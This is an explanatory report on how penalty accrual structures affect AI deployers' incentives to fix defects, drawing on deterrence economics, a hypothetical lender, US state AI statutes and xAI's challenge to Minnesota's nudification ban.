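# How the Way Penalties Accrue Shapes AI Deployers' Compliance

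## What it means for a penalty to accrue

A penalty accrues when the amount a firm owes grows while its violation continues. A library fine, for example, accrues while the book is overdue, unlike a parking ticket, which is a fixed sum. Legislatures have attached accruing penalties to many of the rules on AI, privacy and consumer protection, and these penalties can grow with the number of people affected, the number of days that pass or the size of the firm. The rules that determine how a penalty grows are its accrual structure. Two structures can produce the same total in a given case and still give the firm different reasons to act, because the next customer or day may add to the penalty under one structure when the penalty has already stopped growing under the other. This difference matters most to a firm that finds a defect in a system already running, because it has to decide when to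 repair the defect and, if it has found several, which to repair first.

### Deployers and repeated errors

The firm in that position is usually a deployer, meaning a firm or person that uses an AI system, rather than the developer that builds it. A bank that buys a credit-screening model and runs its loan applications through it is a deployer. The European Union's AI Act defines a deployer as anyone using an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes (European Commission, *Article 3*). The older term was "user" (Yesiltuna, 2026), which readers could easily take to mean the customer. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a 2026 statute, a deployer is a person who does business in the state and deploys automated technology that materially influences decisions about lending, jobs, housing, insurance and similar matters. One firm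 can hold both roles. In the EU, a bank that builds its own screening model and puts it into service under its own name is also a "provider", the Act's word for a developer, but in Colorado a firm that builds a tool purely for internal use is only a deployer.

A faulty model makes the same error for every applicant who meets the faulty condition, whereas a loan officer who misreads a rule gets only their own files wrong, and colleagues may still apply it correctly. In March 2022, Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores, and some scoring models began using a fixed date instead of the current one. The error lasted until April 8. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025) found that by then more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were too low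 by 25 points or more. Equifax is not a typical deployer, because it sells scores to lenders, but a single code change can cause errors across a deployer's decisions in the same way.

A defect can also cause harm slowly. *A Wells Fargo Error Led to 545 Mistaken Home Foreclosures* (Reints, 2018) describes a calculation error in the underwriting tool of Wells Fargo, a large US bank. From March 2010 to April 2018, the tool overestimated attorneys' fees for homeowners in foreclosure. Because of this error, the bank refused a loan modification or repayment plan to 870 customers who should have qualified, and about 545 of them lost their homes. The wrongful refusals averaged roughly nine a month over the eight years.

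The Equifax error is a high-volume harm, meaning one that reaches many people, whether the harm to each is small or large. The Wells Fargo error reached few people but hurt them badly. Correcting the software would have stopped new cases of either error at once, but it would not have helped the people already affected. Some AI defects are harder to remove (a bias learned from training data may require retraining the model), but one change can usually fix a missing notice or a wrong threshold.

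### The five parts of a penalty rule

Any penalty rule has a unit, a rate, a start of the clock, an end of the clock and, sometimes, a cap.

The unit of violation is what the law counts as one violation. It may be a person, an act, a day, a document or a system, and the choice can greatly change the total. Equifax's scoring error is one violation if the unit is the code change, 23 if it is the day, and more than 600,000 if it is the person with a lowered score.

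The rate is the amount charged per unit. It may be fixed, though legislatures often set only a maximum and let a court or agency choose the figure. Instead of counting units, some laws set a revenue-based ceiling, which is a maximum fine expressed as a share of the firm's revenue ("turnover" in European law). Two firms with the same number of victims can then face very different maximum fines because their revenues differ.

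Penalties also differ in when they start to accrue. A per-day penalty counts each day of a violation, including days before anyone detects it. A periodic penalty payment is a daily or weekly charge that starts only if a firm disobeys an order. If an agency discovers a defect that has existed for 400 days, a firm subject to a per-day penalty already owes for all 400. If the law provides only for periodic payments, the firm owes nothing unless it fails to obey the order in time. A cure period gives a firm time after official notice to fix a violation and avoid the penalty. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, an official summary of the state's AI statute, describes a 60-day cure period for actions before 2030.

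A penalty that grows over time may stop growing when the firm repairs the defect, when it notifies the people affected, or when a court gives judgment, and these dates can be far apart. If the law requires a lender to send applicants a notice within 30 days and its software never does, a patch ensures that future applicants get one, but last year's applicants still haven't received theirs. Whether the violations against them are continuing depends on how the legislature or the courts have defined the end of a violation.

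A cap limits the total penalty, so further violations or days add nothing once the total reaches it. With a rate of $1,000 per person and a cap of $1 million, the penalty stops growing after the thousandth person.

### Expected and marginal penalty

A firm that breaks a rule may never have to pay, so the figure in the statute is only half of what it has to consider. The standard treatment comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, analysed lawbreaking as an ordinary choice: people commit an offence if they expect to be better off than they would be by using their time and resources elsewhere. Write Y for the income from the offence, f for the punishment, p for the probability of conviction and U for the value the offender places on money. The expected value of the offence is then

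p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y).

For an offender who cares only about the average monetary result, this reduces to Y − pf. The product pf is the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the firm will have to pay it. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the simplest case, in which a $1,000 fine and a one-in-ten chance of conviction make an expected penalty of $100.

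A 10% chance of paying $1 million and a 50% chance of paying $200,000 have the same expected penalty, but Becker showed that the two deter equally only if the offender is indifferent to risk. An offender who dislikes risk responds more strongly to a larger fine, while one who enjoys risk responds more strongly to a higher chance of conviction. Economists commonly treat firms as indifferent to risk, which is a fair approximation for a large bank but not for a small lender that a single fine could ruin.

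In *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of enforcement research, Heyes (2000) applied Becker's logic to firms. A firm choosing only whether to comply will do so if compliance costs no more than the expected penalty. A firm facing a $400,000 fine would not make a $50,000 repair if the chance of being fined were 10%, because the expected penalty would be $40,000. At 15%, the expected penalty would be $60,000, so the firm would make the repair.

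The overall level of penalties influences whether a firm violates at all, but the extent of the violation depends on the marginal penalty, the expected penalty added by one more violation or one more day. Heyes compared this to the difference between fixed and variable costs, since rent influences whether to open a factory but not how much to produce once it is open. A high marginal penalty creates marginal deterrence, an incentive for a firm that is already breaking the law not to do more or worse. Stigler illustrated the lack of marginal deterrence with a thief who loses a hand for taking $5 and so might as well take $5,000. A low marginal penalty also encourages strategic delay, which means postponing a fix because waiting costs less than complying now.

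The chance of detection rises as violations accumulate. Stigler noted that if each offence has a probability p of leading to detection, the chance of at least one detection in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose one affected person in a thousand sets off an investigation. With 20 people affected, the chance of an investigation is about 2%; with 10,000 it is a near certainty. One more violation can therefore raise the expected penalty both by increasing the amount due and by making the firm more likely to have to pay it. Even a flat fine has some marginal effect through the higher chance of detection, until detection is certain. The formula assumes that victims act independently and are equally likely to complain, which is doubtful for AI defects. For example, people who never received a notice may not know that the law entitled them to one.

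Time has a similar effect. In *Optimal Civil Penalties*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Nash (1986) observed that regulatory violations, unlike many crimes, typically continue until someone catches the violator. Where investigations begin with consumer complaints, the chance of detection is almost zero at first and rises as complaints accumulate. Among firms that the FTC pursued for disobeying earlier orders, the average violation had lasted 3.1 years before detection, though Nash thought 3.6 years was a better estimate.

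Nash also found that the usual formula for an ideal penalty, which divides the harm by the chance of having to pay, can penalize longer violations less. Suppose a violation does $100 of harm a year, and the chance of detection is one in five in the first year, one in four in the second, and certain in the third. The formula gives penalties of $500, $400 and $100. Nash rejected this as public policy, partly because firms would falsify their files to make their violations look older, and preferred a fixed penalty based on how long detection usually takes. That proposal suits a firm that decides once whether to violate. But a deployer with a known defect can reconsider every month, and Nash accepted that for such a firm a penalty that varies with time works better in theory. The economics of deterrence alone therefore does not establish that a penalty should grow by the day, and the case for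 daily growth depends on how it affects the firm's next decision.

### The statutory maximum and the sum a firm pays

The f in Becker's formula is the amount the firm would actually pay, which can be far below the statutory maximum. In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay a single $15 million penalty for the scoring error and many other failings, including poor investigations of consumers' disputes and the return of deleted errors to credit reports. Even if the whole penalty had been for the scoring error, it would have come to about $25 for each of the 600,000 people. A hypothetical statute with a maximum of $1,000 per person would have allowed $600 million.

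Private lawsuits can cost a firm more than the regulator does. A federal court gave preliminary approval in August 2026 to a $100 million settlement over the same three-week error, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). The class may include about 4 million people, which again works out to $25 per person before legal fees. Equifax denies wrongdoing, and the final hearing is set for January 22, 2027 (ConsumerAffairs, *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors*, 2026). The settlement is compensation, not a penalty, but a firm estimating the potential cost of a defect has to include both.

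The same gap appears in a case about an actual AI deployer. Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, used AI models to screen and price applications. One model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that Earnest broke the law each time it used that variable. On this view, every application scored by that model was a violation. But Earnest settled the entire case, including allegations about automatic denials and inaccurate denial notices, with one payment of $2.5 million. It denied the allegations.

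Bargaining, firms' limited means and legal defence each explain part of such gaps. Heyes described models in which a firm can reduce its penalty either by cleaning up or by spending on its legal defence. In some of them, a higher fine leads to more violation because firms put the extra effort into fighting the case. The maximum penalty still influences settlements because it is the worst outcome at trial, but a deployer that treated it as the likely penalty would often greatly overestimate what it should expect to pay.

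### A lender with three defects

An invented example lets us compare accrual structures on the same facts. A lender screens loan applications with an AI tool and discovers three defects.

| Defect | Violations | Harm from each | Harm per month | Cost to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: missing notice | 10,000 applicants a month | $10 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| B: wrongful denial | 20 applicants a month | $20,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
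| C: missing compliance document | 1 document | No direct harm | None | $5,000 |

Defect A is the system's failure to send applicants a notice that it should send. Colorado's statute requires a notice of this kind. When an automated tool has materially influenced a decision against a consumer, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what the decision was and what part the tool played. The $10 stands for small losses, such as time spent finding out what happened or a missed chance to correct a wrong entry.

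Defect B resembles the Wells Fargo error but causes about twice as many wrongful refusals a month. The $20,000 figure is an assumption, but it matches what Wells Fargo first set aside per case, when it reserved $8 million to compensate for an estimated 400 mistaken foreclosures.

Defect C is a gap in the lender's paperwork, such as the compliance records that Colorado deployers must keep for at least three years after a decision. No applicant loses money because a file is incomplete, but the missing document might have led somebody to notice defect A or B.

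A has 500 violations for every one under B, but B causes $400,000 of harm a month, compared with $100,000 for A. They cost the same to fix.

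## Which defect a firm fixes first, and when it waits

Repairing the wrongful denials (B) before the missing notices (A) would prevent more harm, but a lender that cares only about its own costs compares penalties, and the more harmful defect may not carry the larger penalty. One rule determines which defect this lender repairs first, and a second determines whether it makes a repair now or later. Both rules are original to this report and combine Becker's expected penalty with Heyes's comparison between the cost of complying and the expected cost of not complying.

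### The order of repairs

Let a be the amount the law adds to the penalty for each month a defect remains, p the chance that the lender will have to pay, and c the cost of the repair. Each further month of the defect then adds p·a to the expected penalty. Assume for now that p is constant and that a repair stops new penalties without cancelling old ones. The old penalties then don't affect the choice, because the lender's exposure to them is the same whenever it makes the repair.

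Suppose the lender has one repair team, which does S dollars' worth of work a month and handles one defect at a time. A repair that costs c takes c/S months. If the team repairs defect 1 and then defect 2, penalties for defect 1 accrue until the team finishes the first repair, and penalties for defect 2 accrue until it finishes both. The expected penalty over that time is

p·a₁·c₁/S + p·a₂·(c₁ + c₂)/S.

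In the reverse order it is

p·a₂·c₂/S + p·a₁·(c₁ + c₂)/S.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p·(a₂·c₁ − a₁·c₂)/S. Starting with defect 1 is therefore cheaper when a₁·c₂ is larger than a₂·c₁, which is the same as

p·a₁/c₁ > p·a₂/c₂.

So the lender first fixes the defect whose repair avoids the largest expected penalty per dollar spent. The lender can order a longer list by the same rule, comparing two defects at a time.

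A firm can sometimes reduce its total expected penalty by first fixing a defect that carries a smaller penalty. Suppose a team can do $100,000 of work a month and has two defects to fix. One adds $10,000 a month to the expected penalty and costs $100,000 to repair. The other adds $4,000 a month and costs $20,000. The expected penalties that accrue before both are fixed total $12,800 if the team starts with the cheaper repair and $14,800 if it starts with the more expensive one.

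### When waiting is cheaper

The order rule assumes that the lender intends to make every repair, which may not be so. By postponing a repair for a month, the lender keeps c for a month longer and can earn a return on it. If r is the monthly cost of capital (what the lender pays for money, or could earn with it elsewhere), waiting saves r·c and adds p·a to the expected penalty. The lender waits if

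r·c > p·a.

Dividing both sides by c turns this into p·a/c < r, and p·a/c is the same ratio that determines the order of repairs. A repair is like an investment that returns p·a/c a month in avoided penalties. The lender makes the repairs with the highest return first and makes none that returns less than its money would earn elsewhere.

Other savings from delay can go on the left-hand side. If the repaired system costs more to run, for instance because the lender has to send thousands of notices, waiting saves the extra cost. If the lender expects the repair to become 1% cheaper each month, that has about the same effect as adding one percentage point to r. The lender example leaves out both of these savings.

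The rule compares one month with the next, but a one-month wait can easily become permanent. If the costs, the rate and the chance of a sanction stay the same, a firm that waits this month will also wait the next, and a penalty too small to prompt a repair now will never prompt one. Nash made the corresponding point about deterrence, arguing that when the chance of detection is constant, the firm plays the same game every period, so a penalty that deters it in one period deters it in all of them.

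### The lender's three defects

Suppose the lender has a 2% chance of being sanctioned for each defect, and its cost of capital is 1% a month, or a little under 13% a year. Waiting a month then saves $2,000 each on defects A and B, and $50 on the missing compliance document (C), which costs only $5,000 to fix. The table compares these savings with the expected penalty that another month would add under different accrual structures, assuming no cap and 30-day months.

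| Penalty | A: missing notice | B: wrongful denial | C: missing document |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Saved by waiting a month* | *$2,000* | *$2,000* | *$50* |
| $1,000 per violation | $200,000: fix | $400: wait | $0: wait |
| $1,000 a day per defect | $600: wait | $600: wait | $600: fix |
| $100,000 a day per defect | $60,000: fix | $60,000: fix | $60,000: fix |
| Lump sum of any size | $0: wait | $0: wait | $0: wait |
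| Harm divided by chance of sanction | $100,000: fix | $400,000: fix first | $0: wait |

At $1,000 per violation, a month of missing notices adds $10 million to the potential penalty and $200,000 to the expected one, so the lender repairs A at once. A month of wrongful denials adds 20 violations, or $400 in expected penalties, less than the $2,000 the lender saves by waiting, so it delays that repair. The missing document counts as one violation however long it stays missing, so the lender has no reason to hurry to fix it either.

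The lender would repair A and leave B at any rate between $10 and $5,000 per violation, not just at $1,000. Above $5,000 it repairs both, but it still repairs A first because A has 500 times as many violations and costs the same to repair. A legislature can therefore end the delay over B by raising a uniform rate, but to change the order it would have to change the unit of violation or set different rates for different harms.

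Under a per-day penalty, a day with 333 missing notices counts the same as a day with no new wrongful denials, so the lender's priorities depend on the cost of each repair rather than on the number of violations. At $1,000 a day, or any rate between about $83 and $3,333, the lender fixes only the document, the one defect that does no direct harm. At $100,000 a day, it wants to repair everything immediately. If it has only one team, it still starts with the document and has no reason of its own to choose between A and B, although B does four times as much harm.

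The lender already faces the lump sum because of the defects' past effects, and leaving them unfixed for another month doesn't increase it, whether the sum is $10,000 or $10 million.

The last row uses the usual formula for an ideal fine, which sets the expected penalty equal to the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) recommend it in the economics dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of* for cases where the chance of detection is fixed and the offender is indifferent to risk. With a 2% chance of detection, the ideal fine would be $500 for each missing notice (A) and $1 million for each wrongful denial (B). A uniform $1,000 fine is therefore twice the ideal for A and a thousandth of the ideal for B.

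The zero for the missing document counts only direct harm. Polinsky and Shavell distinguish fines for harm itself, such as a chemical spill, from fines for acts that make harm more likely, such as storing the chemicals in a substandard tank. For the second kind, they set the expected fine equal to the expected harm. If the missing document created even a 1% chance each month that a defect as serious as B went unnoticed for a month, the expected harm would be $4,000, far more than the $50 the lender saves by leaving the gap open. They would also add the public cost of imposing the fine to its amount. An agency bears much of that cost once per case, so this part of the fine is closer to a lump sum and gives a firm little reason to act sooner.

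### Marginal deterrence

The idea behind these results predates AI and began as an objection to very high penalties. As Polinsky and Shavell explain, Becker's theory implies that fines should be as high as possible. A $100,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection and a $1 million fine with a 1% chance both have an expected value of $10,000, but the second needs fewer inspectors. Any fine below the maximum therefore wastes money, because the state could raise it, catch fewer people and deter just as much. Taken literally, the argument implies the same maximum fine for every offence.

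Stigler answered this argument with the example of a thief who might as well take $5,000 as $5 because the punishment is the same. He wrote that "Marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence", and that rational enforcement requires the expected penalty to rise with the offender's expected gain, so that a larger offence brings no extra profit. His example for regulatory penalties was a firm that mislabels textiles. Its penalty would be the damage per yard times the number of yards, plus enforcement costs, all divided by the chance of detection, which makes it a per-violation penalty with a rate based on the harm. The American statutes he listed were less consistent. The maximum penalty for exporting apples in improper barrels was a dollar a barrel, while the maximum for exporting grapes in improper baskets was a flat $25.

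A lump sum is not useless, however. Arguedas (2008), in *To Comply or Not To Comply*, modelled a polluter whose fine has a fixed part, F₀, and a part, f, that grows with the distance between its pollution e and the legal standard s. The firm chooses e to minimize

c(e) + p·[F₀ + f(e − s)],

where c(e) is the cost of reducing pollution to e. A firm that violates the standard stops polluting more when the saving from one more unit equals p·f′, the expected increase in the fine. F₀ does not appear in that condition. But a firm that complies avoids F₀ altogether, so a large enough fixed part persuades it to comply in the first place. A lump sum can thus give a lender good reason to test a credit model before using it, and very little reason to repair the model quickly once it has produced violations. The mixture varies widely in practice. Arguedas cites examples from the US Environmental Protection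 Agency in which the part unrelated to the seriousness of the violation ranged from about 3% to 84% of the total.

Whether penalties should rise with harm depends on how an agency finds violations. Shavell (1992) found in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* that graded penalties lead undeterred people to choose less harmful acts, which can justify a steeper scale of penalties than would otherwise be best. This result holds only if the chance of being caught is the same for every act. If the state can set enforcement effort separately for each act, the best penalties are equal, and the state deters more harmful acts by putting more effort into detecting them. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of police who put more effort into catching kidnappers who kill.

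An examiner who reads all the lender's files may find defects A, B and C together, much as a tax auditor may find several errors in one return. The equal 2% chances in the example fit this case. An agency that waits for complaints is more likely to find the defects separately.

Grading penalties by harm can leave minor defects unrepaired when the maximum penalty is low. A wrongful denial does 2,000 times as much harm as a missing notice, so proportionate penalties would have a ratio of 2,000 to 1. If the legislature would not go above $10,000 for a denial, the penalty for a missing notice would be $5. The lender would then repair B, the wrongful denials, which would accrue $4,000 a month in expected penalties, and leave A, the missing notices, which would accrue only $1,000. A flat $10,000 for each would lead the lender to repair both, but A first. Polinsky and Shavell make the general point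 that if penalties are to rise steeply, those for lesser acts may have to be so low that they deter nobody. The same reasoning, taken further, can even justify having no penalty for the mildest acts.

Legislatures and courts seem to grade criminal penalties. *Marginal Deterrence at Work* combined data on US prison inmates' sentences with measures of maximum punishment and monitoring costs in the states over 50 years, and found that sentences rose with the seriousness of the offence, as the theory predicts. This is evidence of how states punish, not of whether offenders respond. It also concerns people choosing among crimes, whereas a deployer with three defects is already committing all of its violations and must choose which to stop.

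### If the chance of a sanction changes

The most doubtful assumption in the example is the constant 2%. If the chance of a sanction rises as violations accumulate, another month adds a second amount to the expected penalty. Write p(n) for the chance after n violations and F(n) for the penalty that has accrued by then. The marginal penalty is approximately

p(n)·F′(n) + p′(n)·F(n).

The first term also appears in the delay rule. The second is the increase in the chance of a sanction, multiplied by everything the firm would already owe.

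The second term can reverse the result for a lump-sum penalty. Suppose the penalty is $1 million and one affected applicant in a million sets off an investigation that leads to a sanction. A month of missing notices raises the chance of a sanction by about one percentage point, which costs the lender $10,000 in expectation, so it repairs A. A month of wrongful denials adds only $20 in expected cost, so the lender still puts off repairing B. For the lender to repair B, each wrongly refused applicant would have to be 100 times as likely to set off an investigation as an applicant who received no notice. That is possible, since an applicant who loses $20,000 has much more reason to complain than one who loses $10.

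Stigler saw the same bias toward volume and concluded that criminals have a strong incentive to attempt very large sums very rarely. The deployer's equivalent is a defect like B, which has few victims but large losses. Agencies can counteract this bias through the cases they choose. Stigler thought they too often pursued many easy cases to improve their records, and he wanted them to pursue frequent violators and those who do the most damage. At $1,000 per violation, raising the chance of a sanction for wrongful denials from 2% to just over 10% would make the lender repair B.

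Frequent violations can raise the penalty as well as the chance of paying it. Shimshack and Ward (2018) note that frequent violators of the US Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution, face severe punishment both under the law and in practice. If AI regulators also punish frequent violators severely, a deployer has even more reason to fix A first.

Nash's figures from the FTC show that the assumption of a constant chance of detection suits some violations better than others. Nash compared how long violations had lasted before detection with the pattern that a constant chance would produce. The pattern did not fit 67 cases of unfair or deceptive practices, which often began with consumer complaints. The agency caught 9 of the 67 firms in the first year and 7 of the remaining 58 in the second, but 16 of the remaining 51 in the third. For 44 firms that had disobeyed earlier orders,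 and which the agency was more likely to be watching already, Nash could not reject a constant chance, though the sample is small. All of these firms were eventually caught, so the data do not show how many firms are never caught.

If the chance of a sanction rises over time, a firm that would otherwise never repair a defect may eventually do so. Suppose the lender has just started using its tool, the penalty is $1,000 per violation, and complaints raise the chance of a sanction for B by half a percentage point each month, starting from 2%. Waiting through the first month adds $500 to the expected penalty, and each later month adds $200 more than the one before. After eight months, waiting another month would cost more than $2,000, so the lender makes the repair. By then it has wrongly refused 160 people, costing them $3.2 million.

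A fixed penalty that gives a firm no incentive to repair a defect may also encourage the firm to conceal it. Nash pointed out that under such a penalty, a firm that escapes detection for one more period keeps its gain from the violation and also earns interest on the penalty it has not yet paid. If a $1 million fine is certain, delaying it by a month at 1% monthly interest earns the firm $10,000.

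The lump-sum result also holds only if old violations remain punishable after a repair. Suppose an inspector looks only at the current state of the system and has a 2% chance of visiting each month. A repair would then remove all risk of the $1 million penalty, and each month of delay would add $20,000 in expected penalties, so the lender would fix all three defects immediately. A missing document may work this way in practice if nobody can tell later that it was ever missing. A wrongful foreclosure can still be punished after a repair because it leaves records and a victim.

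### If one repair affects another

The example treats the three repairs as separate jobs, but repairs to the same software often share testing and release costs. At $1,000 per violation, the lender is already repairing A. If repairing B at the same time added less than $40,000 to the cost, waiting would save the lender less than $400 a month, so it would repair both. The low priority of B is therefore more serious when B requires its own data and a retrained model than when one release can correct both defects.

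Repairing one defect can also expose another. Once the lender starts sending notices, a refused applicant learns that an automated tool played a part in the decision and may then discover that the refusal was wrong. Suppose B has caused 1,200 wrongful denials over five years, with a potential penalty of $1.2 million, and repairing A would make a sanction for B certain. The expected penalty for those denials would rise from $24,000 to $1.2 million. Including that increase, the $200,000 repair would cost the lender about $1.38 million. At a 1% monthly cost of capital, postponing that sum for a month is worth about $13,800, far less than the $200,000 in penalties that A accrues in that time. The lender therefore sends the notices, and because a sanction for wrongful denials is then certain, it also repairs B. If the penalty were $50 per missing notice, however, A would accrue only $10,000 a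 month, and the lender would put off the notices to keep B hidden.

The order rule assumes that the team can begin the next repair as soon as it finishes the last. If the lender instead has a fixed annual budget and cannot split a repair between two years, it may do better to skip a cheap repair with a high return so that it can afford a large one.

### If the firm dislikes risk

Risk aversion makes large exposures more urgent but hardly affects small ones. Suppose a lender is worth $50 million and has logarithmic utility, a common assumption under which the harm from a loss depends on the share of wealth lost. For this lender, a 2% chance of losing $10 million, the potential penalty for a month of missing notices, is as bad as a certain loss of about $223,000, while the expected loss is $200,000. A 2% chance of losing $20,000 over a month of wrongful denials is as bad as a certain loss of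 $400.08, while the expected loss is $400. Even for a lender worth only $1 million, the equivalent certain loss is $404, so fixing B can wait in either case. The same is true of A and B at $1,000 a day.

Limited wealth eventually has the opposite effect. As Heyes noted, a firm cannot pay more than its assets. If the lender has $50 million in assets and penalties for missing notices accrue at $10 million a month, it reaches that limit in five months. Violations after that add nothing to what it can be made to pay.

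### If reputation and compensation count

The lender may also lose customers after a sanction. If it loses the same amount of business however long the defect lasted, the loss works like a lump sum and does not affect when the lender makes repairs, at least while the chance of a sanction is constant. If the loss grows with the harm, it favours repairing B. At $1,000 per violation, the lender would repair B if each wrongful denial cost it another $4,000 in lost business once the case became public.

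Compensation can have a larger effect. Suppose the lender must also compensate its victims in full whenever it pays a penalty. The expected cost of leaving B unrepaired for another month rises from $400 to $8,400, so the lender repairs it, though A still comes first because its expected cost is $202,000. If the penalty is a lump sum, B comes first, because its expected compensation of $8,000 a month exceeds the $2,000 saved by waiting. For A, the two amounts are equal. If each victim instead recovered $25, the average per person before legal fees in the $100 million settlement over Equifax's 2022 scoring error, compensation would add only $10 a month to the expected cost of B's wrongful denials. With a penalty of $1,000 per violation, the lender would then leave B unrepaired.

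## Per-violation penalties and what counts as one violation

The lender example treated each affected applicant as one violation. Legislatures have also used other units, and the choice of unit can change the total penalty more than the dollar amount per violation does. Suppose a missing page on a website leaves 10,000 people without a notice. At $20,000 per person, the maximum penalty is $200 million. At $1 million per missing page, the maximum is $1 million, even though the rate is 50 times higher. The $20,000 rate comes from Colorado's AI statute, and the $1 million rate from a California law on AI developers.

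### Colorado, California and Minnesota

Colorado's SB 26-189, which requires the notice missing in defect A, takes effect on January 1, 2027. A breach is a deceptive trade practice under the state's older Consumer Protection Act, with a penalty of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, a law firm's summary. Only the attorney general can enforce the statute, usually after giving the company a chance to cure the breach. The older act's penalty provision, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, makes each breach a separate violation "with respect to each consumer or transaction involved". If 10,000 applicants receive no notice in a month, the lender could therefore owe up to $200 million. No court has yet applied this rule to the AI statute, but the wording makes it hard to treat the whole month as one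 violation.

A deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses an automated tool, and it must also explain adverse decisions. A refused applicant who receives neither notice could therefore count as two violations. A prominent public notice, such as a link near the application form, is enough to disclose the tool, so a single missing link could produce a violation for every applicant.

Colorado counted violations by consumer or transaction long before it regulated AI. LegalFix's *§ 6-1-112. Civil penalties* (2018) reproduces an earlier version of the provision, which used the same unit and set a maximum of $2,000 per violation and $500,000 for any related series of violations. At the maximum rate, a firm would have reached the $500,000 limit after 250 consumers. The legislature later raised the maximum per violation to $20,000, and to $50,000 where the victim is elderly, according to the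 Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act* summary. The provision no longer includes the $500,000 limit. Had the limit stayed, the tenfold increase in the rate would not have raised the maximum penalty for violations affecting 10,000 people, which is now 400 times higher.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful AI models, not to deployers, but a legislature could copy its wording in a law for deployers. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists the failures it penalizes: not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited statement, not reporting an incident and not following the developer's own safety framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, but the section does not define a violation. A missing document or an unreported incident looks like one violation. If a framework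 requires a daily safety test and the developer skips it for two models over three months, the count could be one, two (one per model) or about 180 (one per missed test).

Minnesota's ban on "nudifying" images carries a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users alter or generate an image so that it realistically shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. A website that runs another company's image model controls the service, so the ban covers deployers as well as developers. An earlier bill would have made $500,000 the minimum penalty.

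The table applies each rate to one defect that affects 10,000 people once each.

| Law | Maximum rate | Unit | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | $20,000 | Consumer or transaction | $200 million |
| California SB 53 | $1 million | Undefined | $1 million if the defect is one violation, $10 billion if each person is |
| Minnesota nudification ban | $500,000 | Access, download or use | $5 billion |

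### xAI's challenge to the Minnesota law

Elon Musk's company xAI develops and operates Grok Imagine, an image generation and editing tool. It sued Minnesota's attorney general on July 27, 2026, five days before the state's ban on AI nudify apps took effect, arguing that the law violates the right to free speech. The company calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 prohibited images could owe $50 billion, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

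The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites an estimate that one social media site's AI image tool produced 3 million realistic sexualized images in its first 11 days. At $500,000 per image, the penalties would total an even larger sum, $1.5 trillion. The law would not have covered every image, since a sexualized image isn't necessarily a nudified one and many of the users were presumably outside Minnesota, but the total shows how quickly per-use penalties can exceed what any company could pay.

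Judge Donovan Frank of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota twice refused to block the law. On July 31, he denied emergency relief because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that the harm was not immediate (*Order*, 2026). The US Justice Department then backed xAI (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). On September 4, Frank also denied a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law while the case continued. He again relied on the delay and found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026).

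xAI's warnings of lost users and penalties of up to $500,000 per violation did not change that result, because the court found that xAI had not shown these losses were likely to happen soon, according to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). Frank did not decide whether the law is constitutional. On October 2, according to MPR News (2026), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold during xAI's appeal. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Neither ruling settles whether a state may charge $500,000 for each use.

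xAI nevertheless changed its product before anyone fined it. Ticong reports that the company said it had disabled nudification for Minnesota users, and that its moderation of their image-editing requests rose by more than 10%. An immediate repair is what the delay rule predicts for a very high marginal penalty. But this is weak evidence, because xAI's own policies already prohibited nudifying real people, and it described the changes in a lawsuit in which it wanted to show that the law was a burden.

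A high penalty per use can also make a service refuse lawful requests. xAI told the court that "$500,000-per-image strict liability and no safe harbor" left it no practical choice but to restrict image editing, according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026). Suppose a service earns one cent from each edit and has a 1% chance of paying the full penalty for an unlawful image. The expected penalty for an unlawful image is $5,000, so the service would lose money on average by accepting requests with more than a one-in-500,000 chance of being unlawful. Few filters are that accurate, and most of the refused requests would be harmless.

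### The Illinois dispute over scans and people

In Illinois, courts and legislators spent years arguing over what counts as one violation. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 regulates the collection of fingerprints, face scans and similar identifiers, and lets people sue over violations (Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026)). It covers employers whose staff clock in by fingerprint and shops that use face recognition. A negligent violation can cost $1,000 and an intentional one $5,000. The money compensates victims rather than going to the state as a penalty, but it accrues in the same way.

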